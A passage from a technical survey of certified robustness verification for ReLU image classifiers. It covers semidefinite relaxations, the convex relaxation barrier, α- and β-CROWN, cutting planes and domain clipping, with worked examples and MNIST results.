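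The clean image $\hat x$ appears only in the first term, so a verifier solves one semidefinite program for each pair of classes and reuses the result for every image. For ten classes, solving these programs took about eight hours per network. The drawback is that the bound subtracts the same amount from every image's margin. If a network has small gradients near real images and large ones elsewhere, the large ones still weaken the certificate for every image.

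Solving these programs at every training step would be far too slow, so Raghunathan and colleagues trained with the dual. Let $M$ hold the coefficients of the objective, let $\langle M,P\rangle$ be the sum of the entrywise products, and let $D=d+m+1$ be the size of the matrix. The diagonal entries of $P$ add up to at most $D$, so for any $c$ with no negative entries,

$$\langle M,P\rangle\;\le\;D\,\lambda^+_{\max}\bigl(M-\mathrm{diag}(c)\bigr)+\sum_i c_i ,$$

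where $\lambda^+_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue, or zero if all eigenvalues are negative. The training procedure adds the right-hand side to the usual loss and adjusts $c$ together with the network's weights. The gradient requires only the leading eigenvector of each matrix. Because every $c$ gives a valid bound, training also produces a certificate as it goes, and this was almost as good as the one from solving the programs fully.

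The resulting MNIST network had 500 hidden neurons and misclassified 4.2% of clean test images. At $\epsilon=0.1$, the certificate proved that no attack could raise the error above 35%, while PGD raised it to about 16%. Wong and Kolter supplied a network of the same size trained with their linear bound, which limited its error to 26%. Each bound gave only a weak guarantee on the network trained with the other, with the semidefinite certificate allowing up to 93% error and the linear bound up to 99%.

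### The ReLU as quadratic constraints

In the second paper, *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, Raghunathan and colleagues relaxed the network itself instead of its gradient. Their starting point is that $h=\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ holds exactly when

$$h\ge0,\qquad h\ge z,\qquad h\,(h-z)=0 .$$

The equation forces $h$ to equal either 0 or $z$, and the inequalities then force it to equal the larger one. An input between $l$ and $u$ satisfies $(x-l)(x-u)\le0$, which is the same as

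$$x^2\;\le\;(l+u)\,x-l\,u .$$

Nothing has been relaxed so far. Every constraint is now linear in the values $x$ and $h$ and in their products, so the next step is to treat the products as variables in their own right. For a network with one hidden layer, let $v=(1,x,h)$ be the column of all values with a 1 on top, and let $P=vv^\top$. The first column of $P$ contains the values themselves, and the rest contains all their products. Write $P[x_jh_r]$ for the entry that stands for the product $x_jh_r$, and similarly for the others. The problem is then to minimise the margin, which is a linear function of the entries $P[h_r]$, subject to

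$$\begin{aligned}
&P[h_r]\ge0,\qquad P[h_r]\ge\textstyle\sum_j W_{rj}P[x_j]+b_r,\\
&P[h_r^2]=\textstyle\sum_j W_{rj}P[x_jh_r]+b_rP[h_r],\\
&P[x_j^2]\le(l_j+u_j)P[x_j]-l_ju_j,\\
&P[1]=1,\qquad P=vv^\top\text{ for some }v .
\end{aligned}$$

The only remaining difficulty is the last condition, which requires $P$ to have rank one. Rank-one matrices do not form a convex set, since the average of two of them usually has rank two. The relaxation therefore requires only that $P$ be positive semidefinite, written $P\succeq0$. Every matrix $vv^\top$ is positive semidefinite, so the new program still includes every real behaviour of the network, and its minimum is a valid lower bound on the margin. If the optimal $P$ has rank one, the bound is exact.

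A positive semidefinite matrix is a sum of matrices of the form $vv^\top$. As *A Unified View of SDP-based Neural Network Verification through Completely Positive Programming* (2022) points out, the constraints apply only to the sum, so one term can violate the ReLU equation in one direction if another violates it by the same amount in the other. The relaxation would be much tighter if each term had to satisfy the equation by itself.

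The same construction works for any perturbation set that linear and quadratic inequalities can describe. For the $\ell_2$ ball, one inequality replaces the limits on the separate inputs:

$$\sum_j P[x_j^2]-2\sum_j\hat x_jP[x_j]+\|\hat x\|_2^2\;\le\;\rho^2 .$$

### Several layers

For a deeper network, $v$ contains the input and the outputs of every hidden layer, and each layer takes the previous layer's outputs as its input. For every hidden layer $k$, the constraints are

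$$\begin{aligned}
&P[x^{(k)}]\ge0,\qquad P[x^{(k)}]\ge W^{(k)}P[x^{(k-1)}]+b^{(k)},\\
&\mathrm{diag}\,P[x^{(k)}x^{(k)\top}]=\mathrm{diag}\bigl(W^{(k)}P[x^{(k-1)}x^{(k)\top}]\bigr)+b^{(k)}\odot P[x^{(k)}],\\
&\mathrm{diag}\,P[x^{(k-1)}x^{(k-1)\top}]\le(l^{(k-1)}+u^{(k-1)})\odot P[x^{(k-1)}]-l^{(k-1)}\odot u^{(k-1)},
\end{aligned}$$

together with $P[1]=1$ and $P\succeq0$ for the whole matrix. Here $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry and $\mathrm{diag}$ picks out the diagonal of a matrix. The limits $l^{(k-1)}$ and $u^{(k-1)}$ apply to the values that enter layer $k$'s weighted sums, so for later layers they are limits on neuron outputs and not on pre-activations. Raghunathan and colleagues computed them with interval arithmetic.

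The third line is optional for the hidden layers, because the limits on the input already imply some limit on every later layer. But without it, the relaxation certified fewer than 10% of the images in the paper's experiments.

The matrix $P$ is large even for small networks. An MNIST network with hidden layers of 200, 100 and 50 neurons has 784 inputs and 350 neurons, so $P$ has 1,135 rows and about 645,000 distinct entries. The linear program for the same network needs only one or two thousand variables.

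### Neuron values as vectors

Geometry explains where the relaxation is tight and where it is loose. A matrix is positive semidefinite exactly when its entries are the dot products of some set of vectors, so we can picture each value in the network as a vector, with a vector $\vec e$ for the constant 1. Since $P[1]=1$, $\vec e$ has length one. The entry $P[x]$ is $\vec x\cdot\vec e$, the component of $\vec x$ along $\vec e$, and $P[x^2]$ is the squared length $\|\vec x\|^2$. In a real network every vector lies along $\vec e$, so its squared length is the square of its value. The relaxation lets vectors tilt away from $\vec e$, which makes their squared lengths larger than the squares of their values.

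The limits on an input become

$$\Bigl\|\vec x-\tfrac{l+u}{2}\,\vec e\Bigr\|\;\le\;\tfrac{u-l}{2},$$

so $\vec x$ lies in a ball centred on the line through $\vec e$. The ReLU equation becomes $\vec h\cdot(\vec h-\vec z)=0$, which makes $\vec h$ perpendicular to $\vec h-\vec z$. The points where this holds form a sphere that has the segment from the origin to $\vec z$ as its diameter. The output vector must lie on this sphere, and the two linear constraints restrict it to the part where $\vec h\cdot\vec e$ is at least 0 and at least $\vec z\cdot\vec e$.

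The sphere has its centre at $\tfrac12\vec z$ and radius $\tfrac12\|\vec z\|$, so the largest output it allows is

$$\max\;\vec h\cdot\vec e\;=\;\tfrac12\bigl(\vec z\cdot\vec e+\|\vec z\|\bigr).$$

If $\vec z$ lies along $\vec e$, this equals the true output, $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$. Otherwise it can exceed the true output by $\tfrac12(\|\vec z\|-|\vec z\cdot\vec e|)$, which grows as $\vec z$ gets longer while $\vec z\cdot\vec e$ stays fixed. The optional constraints on hidden layers help so much because they limit the lengths of the vectors that enter the next layer.

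### The two-neuron example, certified

In the example, $x_1$ and $x_2$ lie between $-1$ and $1$, the pre-activations are $z_1=x_1+x_2$ and $z_2=x_1-x_2$, and the margin is $2.5-h_1-h_2$. The true minimum margin is $0.5$, but the triangle relaxation gives a lower bound of $-0.5$.

In the semidefinite relaxation, $\vec x_1$ and $\vec x_2$ may be any vectors of length at most 1. Adding the largest outputs of the two neurons gives

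$$\vec h_1\cdot\vec e+\vec h_2\cdot\vec e\;\le\;\vec x_1\cdot\vec e+\tfrac12\bigl(\|\vec x_1+\vec x_2\|+\|\vec x_1-\vec x_2\|\bigr).$$

The first term is at most 1. The two lengths in the second are the diagonals of a parallelogram with sides $\vec x_1$ and $\vec x_2$, and the squares of the diagonals add up to

$$\|\vec x_1+\vec x_2\|^2+\|\vec x_1-\vec x_2\|^2\;=\;2\|\vec x_1\|^2+2\|\vec x_2\|^2\;\le\;4 .$$

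Two numbers whose squares add up to at most 4 have a sum of at most $2\sqrt2$. Therefore $h_1+h_2\le1+\sqrt2\approx2.414$, the margin is at least $0.086$, and the relaxation certifies the input.

The bound cannot be any better, because some vectors attain it. Let $\vec x_1=\vec e$, and let $\vec x_2$ be a vector of length 1 perpendicular to $\vec e$. The relaxed inputs then have the values $x_1=1$ and $x_2=0$, but the square of $x_2$ is 1, which is impossible for a real number with value 0. Both pre-activation vectors have length $\sqrt2$ and value 1, and the outputs

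$$\vec h_1=\tfrac{1+\sqrt2}{2}\,\vec e+\tfrac12\vec x_2,\qquad \vec h_2=\tfrac{1+\sqrt2}{2}\,\vec e-\tfrac12\vec x_2$$

satisfy every constraint. Each has a value of about $1.207$. The real network outputs 1 for both neurons at this input, and the triangle relaxation allows $1.5$.

These vectors also show how the pieces of $P$ can cancel. Along $\vec e$, the first neuron has $z_1=1$ and $h_1\approx1.207$, so $h_1(h_1-z_1)=0.25$. Along $\vec x_2$, it has $z_1=1$ and $h_1=0.5$, which gives $-0.25$. The two values add to zero, so the sum of the pieces satisfies the ReLU equation even though neither piece does on its own.

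The triangle relaxation gives the same answer as if both pre-activation vectors could have length 2 at once. When a pre-activation has value 1 and its vector has length 2, the sphere allows an output of up to $\tfrac12(1+2)=1.5$, which is also the triangle's limit. The semidefinite relaxation also allows either vector to have length 2, but then the other must have length 0. This joint limit makes the semidefinite bound tighter, and it exists because both neurons depend on the same inputs.

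If the perturbation set is the $\ell_2$ ball of radius 1 instead of the box, the squared lengths of the two input vectors sum to at most 1. The same calculation then gives $h_1+h_2\le2$, which is exact. For the original box in this example, the gradient certificate from the first paper also gives $0.086$. It is weaker on larger networks, where its single bound has to cover every image.

### For a single neuron, the triangle is tighter

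Without a second neuron, the advantage disappears. Take one input between $l$ and $u$ and one output $h=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$. The limit on the length of $\vec x$ gives

$$h\;\le\;\tfrac12\Bigl(x+\sqrt{(l+u)\,x-l\,u}\Bigr).$$

This curve meets the ReLU at both ends of the range. In between, it bulges above the straight line that the triangle uses, except when $l=-u$, where the two coincide, as they do for both neurons in the example. With a range from $-4$ to $1$, the semidefinite relaxation allows an output of 1 at $x=0$, while the triangle allows only $0.8$.

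The semidefinite relaxation does worse on stable neurons. A neuron whose input $x$ lies between $-4$ and $0$ is always off, and the triangle relaxation fixes its output at $0$, whereas the semidefinite relaxation allows an output of $0.5$ at $x=-1$. The semidefinite bound for a whole network can therefore be looser than the linear one when errors like these outweigh the gain from the joint constraints.

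In 2021, Batten, Kouvaros and colleagues fixed this in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Layer-based Semidefinite Relaxations and Linear Cuts* by adding the upper line of each triangle to the semidefinite program. They proved that the combined program is at least as tight as either relaxation alone. With these lines added, the entries $P[x]$ and $P[h]$ of any allowed matrix satisfy every constraint of the linear program and give the same margin there, so the combined program cannot reach a margin above the linear program's maximum. In the two-neuron example, the extra lines do not change the result, since $1.207$ is already below the limit of $1.5$.

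### How far apart the two bounds can be

Raghunathan and colleagues also proved that the advantage can grow with the size of the network. Their result concerns networks with one hidden layer, no offsets, and weights that are each $+1$ or $-1$ at random. The clean input is zero, $\epsilon=1$, and the quantity to bound is the sum of all $m$ outputs. The linear program then always gives an upper bound of at least $\tfrac12md$. With probability at least $1-e^{-(d+m)}$, the semidefinite program gives at most

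$$\gamma\,\bigl(m\sqrt d+d\sqrt m\bigr),$$

where $\gamma$ is a constant that doesn't depend on $m$ or $d$. If the two dimensions are equal, the ratio between the bounds grows in proportion to $\sqrt d$.

One feasible point is enough to show that the linear program's bound is loose. Each neuron sums $d$ inputs between $-1$ and $1$ with weights of $\pm1$, so its pre-activation ranges from $-d$ to $d$. At $x=0$ the upper line of its triangle is at $\tfrac12d$. The linear program allows all $m$ neurons to be on their upper lines at once, which gives a value of $\tfrac12md$.

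For the semidefinite program, let $H^2=\sum_r\|\vec h_r\|^2$. The ReLU equation gives $\|\vec h_r\|^2=\vec h_r\cdot\vec z_r$, and each $\vec z_r$ is a weighted sum of input vectors of length at most 1. Therefore

$$H^2=\sum_{r,j}W_{rj}\,\vec h_r\cdot\vec x_j\;\le\;\|W\|_2\,H\,\sqrt d,$$

where $\|W\|_2$ is the largest factor by which $W$ can stretch a vector. Dividing by $H$ gives $H\le\|W\|_2\sqrt d$. The sum of the $m$ outputs is at most $\sqrt m\,H$, and hence at most $\sqrt{md}\,\|W\|_2$. Random signs mostly cancel, so $\|W\|_2$ is only of order $\sqrt m+\sqrt d$, which completes the proof.

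For $m=d=500$, the linear bound is at least 125,000 and the semidefinite bound is at most about 22,400. The true maximum is at least as large as the total of the real network's outputs for any allowed input. If each input is $+1$ or $-1$ at random, that total is about $0.4\,m\sqrt d$ on average. If each input's sign instead matches the sign of its column's sum, the total is at least about $0.8\,d\sqrt m$. The semidefinite bound therefore exceeds the true maximum by at most a constant factor, while the linear bound gets steadily worse as $m$ and $d$ grow.

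The assumptions favour the semidefinite program. Every neuron has a wide range centred on zero, where the triangle's error is greatest and where the semidefinite relaxation is at least as tight as the triangle on a single neuron. All the outputs also have equal weights with the same sign. Trained networks have more structure, and the theorem does not give the size of the gap for them. Chiu and colleagues later found a gap of the same form, up to a factor of $\sqrt n$ for $n$ inputs, between a semidefinite relaxation and bound propagation on the $\ell_2$ ball.

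### Three MNIST networks

To measure the gap on trained networks, Raghunathan and colleagues ran their relaxation on three MNIST classifiers, with $\epsilon=0.1$ and the same 1,000 random test images for each. None had been trained to suit the new relaxation:

- Grad-NN is the network with 500 hidden neurons from the first paper, trained with the gradient certificate.
- LP-NN has the same size, and Wong and Kolter trained it with their linear bound.
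- PGD-NN is the four-layer network on which the linear relaxation certified nothing. It has hidden layers of 200, 100 and 50 neurons, and its training combined the ordinary loss with the loss under a 40-step PGD attack at $\epsilon=0.3$.

| | Grad-NN | LP-NN | PGD-NN |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD upper bound | 85% | 82% | 91% |
| Verified accuracy, semidefinite relaxation | 80% | 80% | 82% |
| Verified accuracy, linear relaxation | 3% | 78% | 0% |
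| Verified accuracy, gradient certificate | 65% | 7% | not applicable |

Each of the two older methods does well only on the network trained for it. The semidefinite relaxation certifies at least 80% of the images on all three networks. It also beats each older method on that method's own network, by 15 percentage points on Grad-NN and by two on LP-NN, where the linear bound was only four points below the PGD upper bound.

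Unstable neurons, which can switch between on and off, explain the linear results. On a typical image, they make up 20% of LP-NN's hidden neurons and 75% of Grad-NN's, so the triangle relaxation introduces error at a much smaller share of LP-NN's neurons.

The gap between the linear and semidefinite results may be smaller than the table suggests. For PGD-NN, both relaxations used ranges from interval arithmetic, which are loose in later layers, and tighter ranges help both. Dathathri and colleagues later solved the semidefinite relaxation for PGD-NN and got a verified accuracy of 83.0% with ranges from interval arithmetic and 91.2% with ranges from CROWN, close to their PGD upper bound of 93.4%. Much of the original nine-point gap to the attack therefore came from the ranges, and most of the images in that gap were probably safe.

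In the same study, the linear relaxation certified 26.6% of the images on PGD-NN instead of none, and 39.5% on Grad-NN instead of 3%. Better ranges cannot explain the change on Grad-NN, because interval arithmetic is already exact for a first hidden layer, so the two studies must have differed in some other way too. The semidefinite relaxation still certified far more of the 500 images in that comparison, 91.0% on PGD-NN and 85.2% on Grad-NN. On LP-NN the two relaxations certified nearly the same share, 80.2% and 79.4%.

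On a four-core processor, a commercial solver took about 25 minutes per image for the semidefinite program and five for the linear one, so 1,000 images would take more than 17 days with the semidefinite program. Raghunathan and colleagues note that the semidefinite program for a convolutional MNIST network was too large for standard solvers, although convolutional networks resist attacks better. PGD fooled the convolutional network on fewer than 3% of images, compared with 9% for PGD-NN.

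### Exact verification on similar networks

Around the same time, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, showed that a complete verifier could handle networks of this size. Their method gives each unstable neuron a variable $a$ that must be 0 or 1, and requires

$$h\ge0,\qquad h\ge z,\qquad h\le u\,a,\qquad h\le z-l\,(1-a).$$

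The neuron is off when $a=0$ and on when $a=1$. If $a$ can take any value between 0 and 1, the constraints describe the triangle. A solver starts from that relaxation and splits into cases only where necessary. To keep the number of cases low, the verifier first runs interval arithmetic, then uses linear programs to tighten the ranges of neurons that still look unstable.

How well this works depends mostly on the number of unstable neurons. One of the networks had two hidden layers of 200 neurons and was trained with PGD attacks and a penalty on large first-layer weights. On average, only 55 of its 400 neurons were unstable. The verifier decided all 10,000 test images in about ten hours on eight processors, or 3.7 seconds per image. The exact error at $\epsilon=0.1$ was 9.74%. PGD had given a lower bound of 9.03%, and the best earlier certificate, from Dvijotham and colleagues' dual method,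 had given an upper bound of 15.41%.

Grad-NN was much harder, with an average of 298 unstable neurons out of 500. With 20 minutes per image, the verifier certified 69% of the images, found adversarial examples for 14%, and ran out of time on 16%. The semidefinite relaxation, which is incomplete, certified 80% of its own sample from the same test set. Even the older gradient certificate succeeded on 372 images that the exact verifier left undecided. The comparison is only approximate, because Tjeng and colleagues also required perturbed pixels to stay within the valid brightness range, which makes the perturbation set smaller. But it shows that a complete verifier with a time limit can prove less than a tight relaxation when many neurons are unstable.

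Small changes to such a network can make exact verification much easier. Tjeng and colleagues set the smallest 80% of Grad-NN's first-layer weights and the smallest 25% of its output weights to zero, and rescaled the others. Clean error rose only from 4.18% to 4.22%, time-outs fell from 16% of images to 3%, and verified accuracy rose to 82%. The certificates apply only to the altered network, so this approach doesn't help to verify a network as it stands.

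## The limit of neuron-by-neuron linear relaxations and the ways past it, from 2019

In the comparisons of 2018, linear bounds certified few images on independently trained networks. Fast methods such as Wong and Kolter's choose their slopes by a simple rule instead of solving the linear program, so better optimisation might have recovered most of the missing certificates. Alternatively, the linear program itself might have been too loose for any optimisation to help. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* tested these two possibilities by solving the program exactly, which took a lot of computation.

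### The best possible triangle bound

The paper first defines a class of methods. Each one replaces an activation $x=\sigma(z)$ with two inequalities,

$$\underline\sigma(z)\;\le\;x\;\le\;\overline\sigma(z),$$

where $\underline\sigma$ is convex, $\overline\sigma$ is concave, and both hold over the neuron's proven range. For a ReLU, the tightest such pair is the triangle. The best bound in the class is therefore the optimum of the triangle linear program, with every pre-activation bound also solved to its optimum. Fast-Lin, CROWN, DeepPoly and Wong and Kolter's pass all belong to the class and can at most match this bound.

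The paper proves that the relaxed problem and its dual have the same optimum, so taking the dual doesn't help. Dvijotham and colleagues had shown that, for ReLUs, a dual with the exact activations does no better than the relaxed problem, and the paper extends their result to sigmoid, tanh and some forms of max pooling.

To compute the best bound for one image, the researchers solved two linear programs for every hidden neuron, layer by layer, and then one for each rival class. The programs within a layer don't depend on one another, so a cluster of 1,000 processor nodes could solve them in parallel. The experiments took more than 22 CPU-years and covered fully connected and convolutional networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, trained normally, against PGD attacks, or with Wong and Kolter's bound. For comparison, the researchers also ran Wong and Kolter's fast pass, the PGD attack, and Tjeng and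 colleagues' exact verifier with a one-hour limit.

The paper reports error rates for the MNIST networks. Converted to verified accuracy, some of the results are:

| Network and perturbation | Fast pass | Best triangle bound | Exact verifier, one-hour limit | PGD upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training, two layers of 100, $\epsilon=0.1$ | 28.7% | 38.4% | 65.6% | 84.1% |
| PGD training, one layer of 500, $\epsilon=0.1$ | 32.5% | 39.9% | 69.2% | 88.5% |
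| Normal training, two layers of 100, $\epsilon=0.03$ | 24.2% | 34.3% | 51.3% | 79.6% |
| Wong and Kolter's training, two layers of 100, $\epsilon=0.1$ | 81.7% | 82.8% | 85.6% | 86.6% |

On the first three networks, solving every triangle relaxation exactly gained 7 to 10 percentage points but still left a gap of at least 45 points to the PGD upper bound. A weak attack cannot explain all of that gap, because the exact verifier, despite often running out of time, certified 17 to 29 points more than the best triangle bound. No method in the class can certify those additional images.

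A second experiment used ten images per dataset to find the largest $\epsilon$ that each method could certify. On the MNIST networks with normal or PGD training, the smallest $\epsilon$ at which the PGD attack succeeded was typically 1.5 to 5 times the best certified value, and on CIFAR-10 it was 1.5 to 2 times that value. The sample was small, but the gap appeared on every network. The paper calls this limit the convex relaxation barrier.

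The barrier applies to any method that relaxes each ReLU separately over the range of its scalar input, but not to semidefinite relaxations, relaxations that treat a ReLU together with the weighted sum before it, or methods that split the problem into cases.

### Optimised slopes stay within the barrier

CROWN's area rule for the lower line $h\ge\alpha z$ can choose badly, as the margin $2.5+h_1-h_2$ showed. In 2021 Xu, Zhang and colleagues introduced α-CROWN, which treats every slope as a variable and improves it by gradient ascent. In that example, with the slope left free, the backward pass gives

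$$2.5+h_1-h_2\;\ge\;1.5-\left|\alpha-\tfrac12\right|-\left(\alpha+\tfrac12\right).$$

With CROWN's choice of $\alpha=1$, the lower bound is $-0.5$. Lowering $\alpha$ raises the bound until $\alpha=\tfrac12$, where it reaches the exact value of $0.5$. Each gradient step requires one more pass through the network. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes how α-CROWN optimises the pre-activation bounds and the final bound together.

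Adjusting the slope $\alpha$ cannot break the barrier. For any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, $\alpha z$ is at most $\max(z,0)$, so the region above the line contains the triangle. With given pre-activation bounds, α-CROWN can therefore at most match the triangle linear program. The pre-activation bounds have the same limit, because each is computed the same way on an earlier part of the network. In the original two-neuron example, where the margin is $2.5-h_1-h_2$, the backward pass uses only upper lines, so there is no slope to adjust and the bound stays at $-0.5$.

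### Tighter inequalities over all of a neuron's inputs

The triangle treats the pre-activation as a single number and ignores the inputs that produced it. Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, relax the weighted sum and the ReLU together. For the first neuron of the example, $h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)$, the upper line of the triangle is $h_1\le\tfrac12(x_1+x_2)+1$. Two stronger inequalities also hold:

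$$h_1\le 1+x_1,\qquad h_1\le 1+x_2 .$$

The second bound, $h_1\le1+x_2$, holds because $x_1\le1$ gives $x_1+x_2\le1+x_2$, and $1+x_2$ is never negative. The average of the two bounds is the triangle's upper line. The same reasoning gives $h_2\le1-x_2$ for the second neuron. Adding the bounds on $h_1$ and $h_2$ gives $h_1+h_2\le2$, so the margin is at least $0.5$, which is its exact minimum. The triangle gives $-0.5$ and the semidefinite relaxation gives $0.086$.

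In general, let a neuron have output $y$ and inputs $x_i$ with weights $w_i$. Let $p_i$ be the end of $x_i$'s range that makes $w_ix_i$ smallest, and $q_i$ the end that makes it largest. For a set $I$ of inputs, let $\ell(I)$ be the pre-activation when the inputs in $I$ are at $p_i$ and the others are at $q_i$. Choose $I$ and one more input $k$ so that $\ell(I)\ge0$, but adding $k$ to $I$ makes the pre-activation negative. Then

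$$y\;\le\;\sum_{i\in I}w_i(x_i-p_i)\;+\;\frac{\ell(I)}{q_k-p_k}\,(x_k-p_k).$$

With only one input, $I$ is empty and the inequality gives the upper line of the triangle. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues proved that all these inequalities, together with $y\ge0$, $y\ge z$ and the input ranges, describe the tightest convex region for one neuron whose inputs vary over a box.

The improvement can grow with the number of inputs. For example, suppose a neuron adds up $n$ inputs between $-1$ and $1$. When half of them are $1$ and half are $-1$, the pre-activation and true output are both 0, but the triangle relaxation allows any output up to $n/2$. The new relaxation allows only 0, because it is exact at every corner of the box.

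The drawback is the number of inequalities, which can reach about $5\times10^{30}$ for a neuron with 100 inputs. A verifier doesn't need to list them all, because at any point it can find the most restrictive one in time proportional to the number of inputs. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues built two verifiers on this. OptC2V solves a linear program and adds inequalities as it needs them. FastC2V is a fast method that works backward like CROWN and uses the new inequalities in place of a neuron's upper line where they are tighter. In their experiments, FastC2V, which is outside the neuron-by-neuron class, did better than the exact triangle linear program, the best possible method in that class.

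### Constraints on groups of neurons

These inequalities still treat every neuron separately. Suppose that $x$ lies between $-1$ and $1$, that two neurons both compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, and that the margin is $0.25+h_1-h_2$. The outputs are equal, so the margin is always $0.25$. At $x=0$, however, the triangle allows $h_1=0$ and $h_2=0.5$, which gives $-0.25$. Each neuron has only one input, so the new inequalities are no tighter than the triangle. Adding the constraint $h_2\le h_1$, which involves both neurons, removes the error.

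Multi-neuron methods compute constraints of this kind. kPoly computes a joint convex region for small groups of neurons in the same layer, and the later PRIMA approximates these regions to handle more groups. In the two-neuron example, the joint region gives $h_1+h_2\le2$ directly and certifies the input. The amount of computation depends on the size and number of the groups. A layer with 100 unstable neurons has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples, so a verifier has to use a subset of them. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues found that their own methods, which need less computation, were competitive with kPoly and in several cases certified more images.

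For a network with one hidden layer, the bound would be exact if the relaxation used the smallest convex region containing all the layer's possible joint outputs. The margin is linear in those outputs, so it has the same minimum over the region as over the outputs themselves. But finding that region is generally as hard as exact verification.

With two hidden layers, even a perfect joint region for each layer can fail. Let $x$ lie between $-1$ and $1$, and let

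$$a_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x),\quad a_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(-x),\quad b_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(a_1),\quad b_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(a_1-a_2),\quad \text{margin}=0.25-b_1+b_2 .$$

Since $a_1-a_2=x$, both $b_1$ and $b_2$ equal $a_1$, and the margin is always $0.25$. The inputs $x=1$ and $x=-1$ give $(a_1,a_2)=(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, so any convex region for the first layer must contain their midpoint, where $x=0$ and $a_1=a_2=0.5$. Even if the second layer is computed exactly, this point gives $b_1=0.5$, $b_2=0$ and a margin of $-0.25$. Even the tightest layer-by-layer convex relaxation includes this point, and excluding it requires a constraint that links the layers. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* states more generally that, for networks with several hidden layers, the tightest convex region for the whole network is strictly smaller than the one obtained by relaxing the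 layers separately.

### Branch-and-bound with split constraints

Splitting an unstable neuron into its on and off cases removes its relaxation error. It also restricts the inputs in each case, since the neuron is on only where $z\ge0$. An ordinary backward pass ignores this restriction because it minimises the final linear function over the whole input box.

This can make the bound looser after a split than before it. Let $x$ lie between $-1$ and $1$, let $h=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, and let the margin be $0.5+2h-x$, where an always-on neuron carries $x$ forward. Without splitting, the lower line $h\ge\tfrac12x$ gives the exact minimum, $0.5$. In the off case, $h=0$ and the margin is $0.5-x$, whose minimum over the box is $-0.5$, at $x=1$, even though the neuron is off only when $x\le 0$.

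β-CROWN, which Wang, Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2021, gives each split constraint a multiplier $\beta\ge0$. In the off case $x\le0$, so adding $\beta x$ can only lower the expression:

$$0.5-x\;\ge\;0.5-(1-\beta)\,x .$$

With $\beta=1$ the bound is $0.5$ again. The on case works the same way with $-\beta x$. The verifier improves the $\beta$ values and the slopes together by gradient ascent, and a GPU can process many cases at once. The method is complete because it can split every unstable neuron if necessary.

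In the two-neuron example, branching needs three cases. If the first neuron is off, the margin is at least $0.5$. If it is on, the bound is still $-0.5$, so the verifier has to split the second neuron too. Both resulting cases then give a bound of $0.5$.

The pre-activation bounds usually don't improve as neurons are split. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) explains that β-CROWN could in principle tighten them in every case, but that hidden neurons outnumber outputs by several orders of magnitude. Existing verifiers therefore compute these bounds once at the start and then optimise only the final bound, so the triangles of neurons that a case has not yet split stay as wide as before.

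### Why branching weakens as unstable neurons multiply

Branching works well if a few neurons cause most of the error. If the error is spread over many neurons, the verifier has to split many of them in every branch before the bound becomes positive.

Copies of the two-neuron example show that the number of cases can grow exponentially with the number of unstable neurons. Take $n$ copies, each with its own two inputs, and let the margin be $2n+0.5$ minus the sum of all $2n$ outputs. The true minimum is still $0.5$, but the triangle overestimates each pair's maximum total by 1, so its bound is $0.5-n$. A single unresolved pair makes the bound negative, so every case has to resolve all $n$ pairs. Each pair takes three cases, for a total of $3^n$. With 20 unstable neurons that is 59,049 cases, and with 40 it is about 3.5 billion.

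Real networks can be easier to verify than this, because some unstable neurons hardly affect the margin and a good verifier splits the important ones first. But the pattern fits Tjeng and colleagues' results, where the network with far more unstable neurons was much harder to verify exactly.

### Cutting planes

The $n$ copies are difficult only because the verifier repeatedly derives the same fact about each pair. Adding the cut $h_1+h_2\le2$ for every pair replaces $3^n$ cases with $n$ inequalities.

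GCP-CROWN (2022) makes it possible to use cuts in bound propagation. Like a split constraint, each cut gets a multiplier $\mu\ge0$. For one pair,

$$2.5-h_1-h_2\;\ge\;2.5-h_1-h_2+\mu\,(h_1+h_2-2),$$

because the term in brackets is never positive. For $\mu$ up to 1, the triangle's limit of 3 on $h_1+h_2$ turns the right-hand side into a bound of $\mu-0.5$. Raising $\mu$ from 0 to 1 therefore moves the bound from $-0.5$ to the exact $0.5$. A cut may involve neurons in different layers, so cuts can also exclude points that no layer-by-layer relaxation can. In the two-layer example above, the cut $b_1\le b_2$ would be enough.

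The difficulty is finding useful cuts. Integer-programming solvers can generate them, but this becomes slow on large networks. BICCOS (2024) infers cuts from the branching itself. Let $a_r$ be 1 if neuron $r$ is on and 0 if it is off, as in Tjeng and colleagues' formulation, and suppose the verifier has proved safety for every input that turns neuron 3 on and neuron 8 off. No counterexample can have that combination, so the verifier may add

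$$a_3+(1-a_8)\;\le\;1$$

to all the remaining cases. Strictly, real behaviours of the network can violate this inequality, but only behaviours that the verifier has already proved safe. Such a cut excludes the most when it involves few neurons. Every cut also adds a multiplier to optimise in each case.

### Domain clipping

Clip-and-Verify updates the pre-activation bounds that β-CROWN leaves fixed. Each case comes with linear constraints on the input. Some come from the splits, and others follow because only inputs with a negative margin still matter. Bound propagation has already produced these constraints, so obtaining them takes almost no extra computation. Zhou and colleagues use them in two ways.

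Suppose the stored lower bound for a neuron is $x_1+2x_2$, with both inputs between $-1$ and $1$, and a case adds the constraint $x_1+x_2\ge1$. Over the original box, the neuron's lower bound is $-3$. Relaxed clipping uses the constraint to shrink the box. Since $x_2\le1$, the constraint implies $x_1\ge0$, and likewise $x_2\ge0$. Over the smaller box, the lower bound rises to $0$. The same smaller box also improves the bounds of every other neuron in the network.

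Complete clipping applies the constraint directly to each neuron. With a multiplier $\beta$, the lower bound becomes

$$\max_{\beta\ge0}\;\bigl(\beta-|1-\beta|-|2-\beta|\bigr).$$

This function consists of straight pieces that meet at $\beta=1$ and $\beta=2$, so the verifier only has to check those points. The maximum, at $\beta=2$, is 1, which is exactly the smallest value $x_1+2x_2$ can take under the constraint. With $n$ inputs, sorting $n$ such points takes most of the computation. For several constraints, the method adjusts one multiplier at a time.

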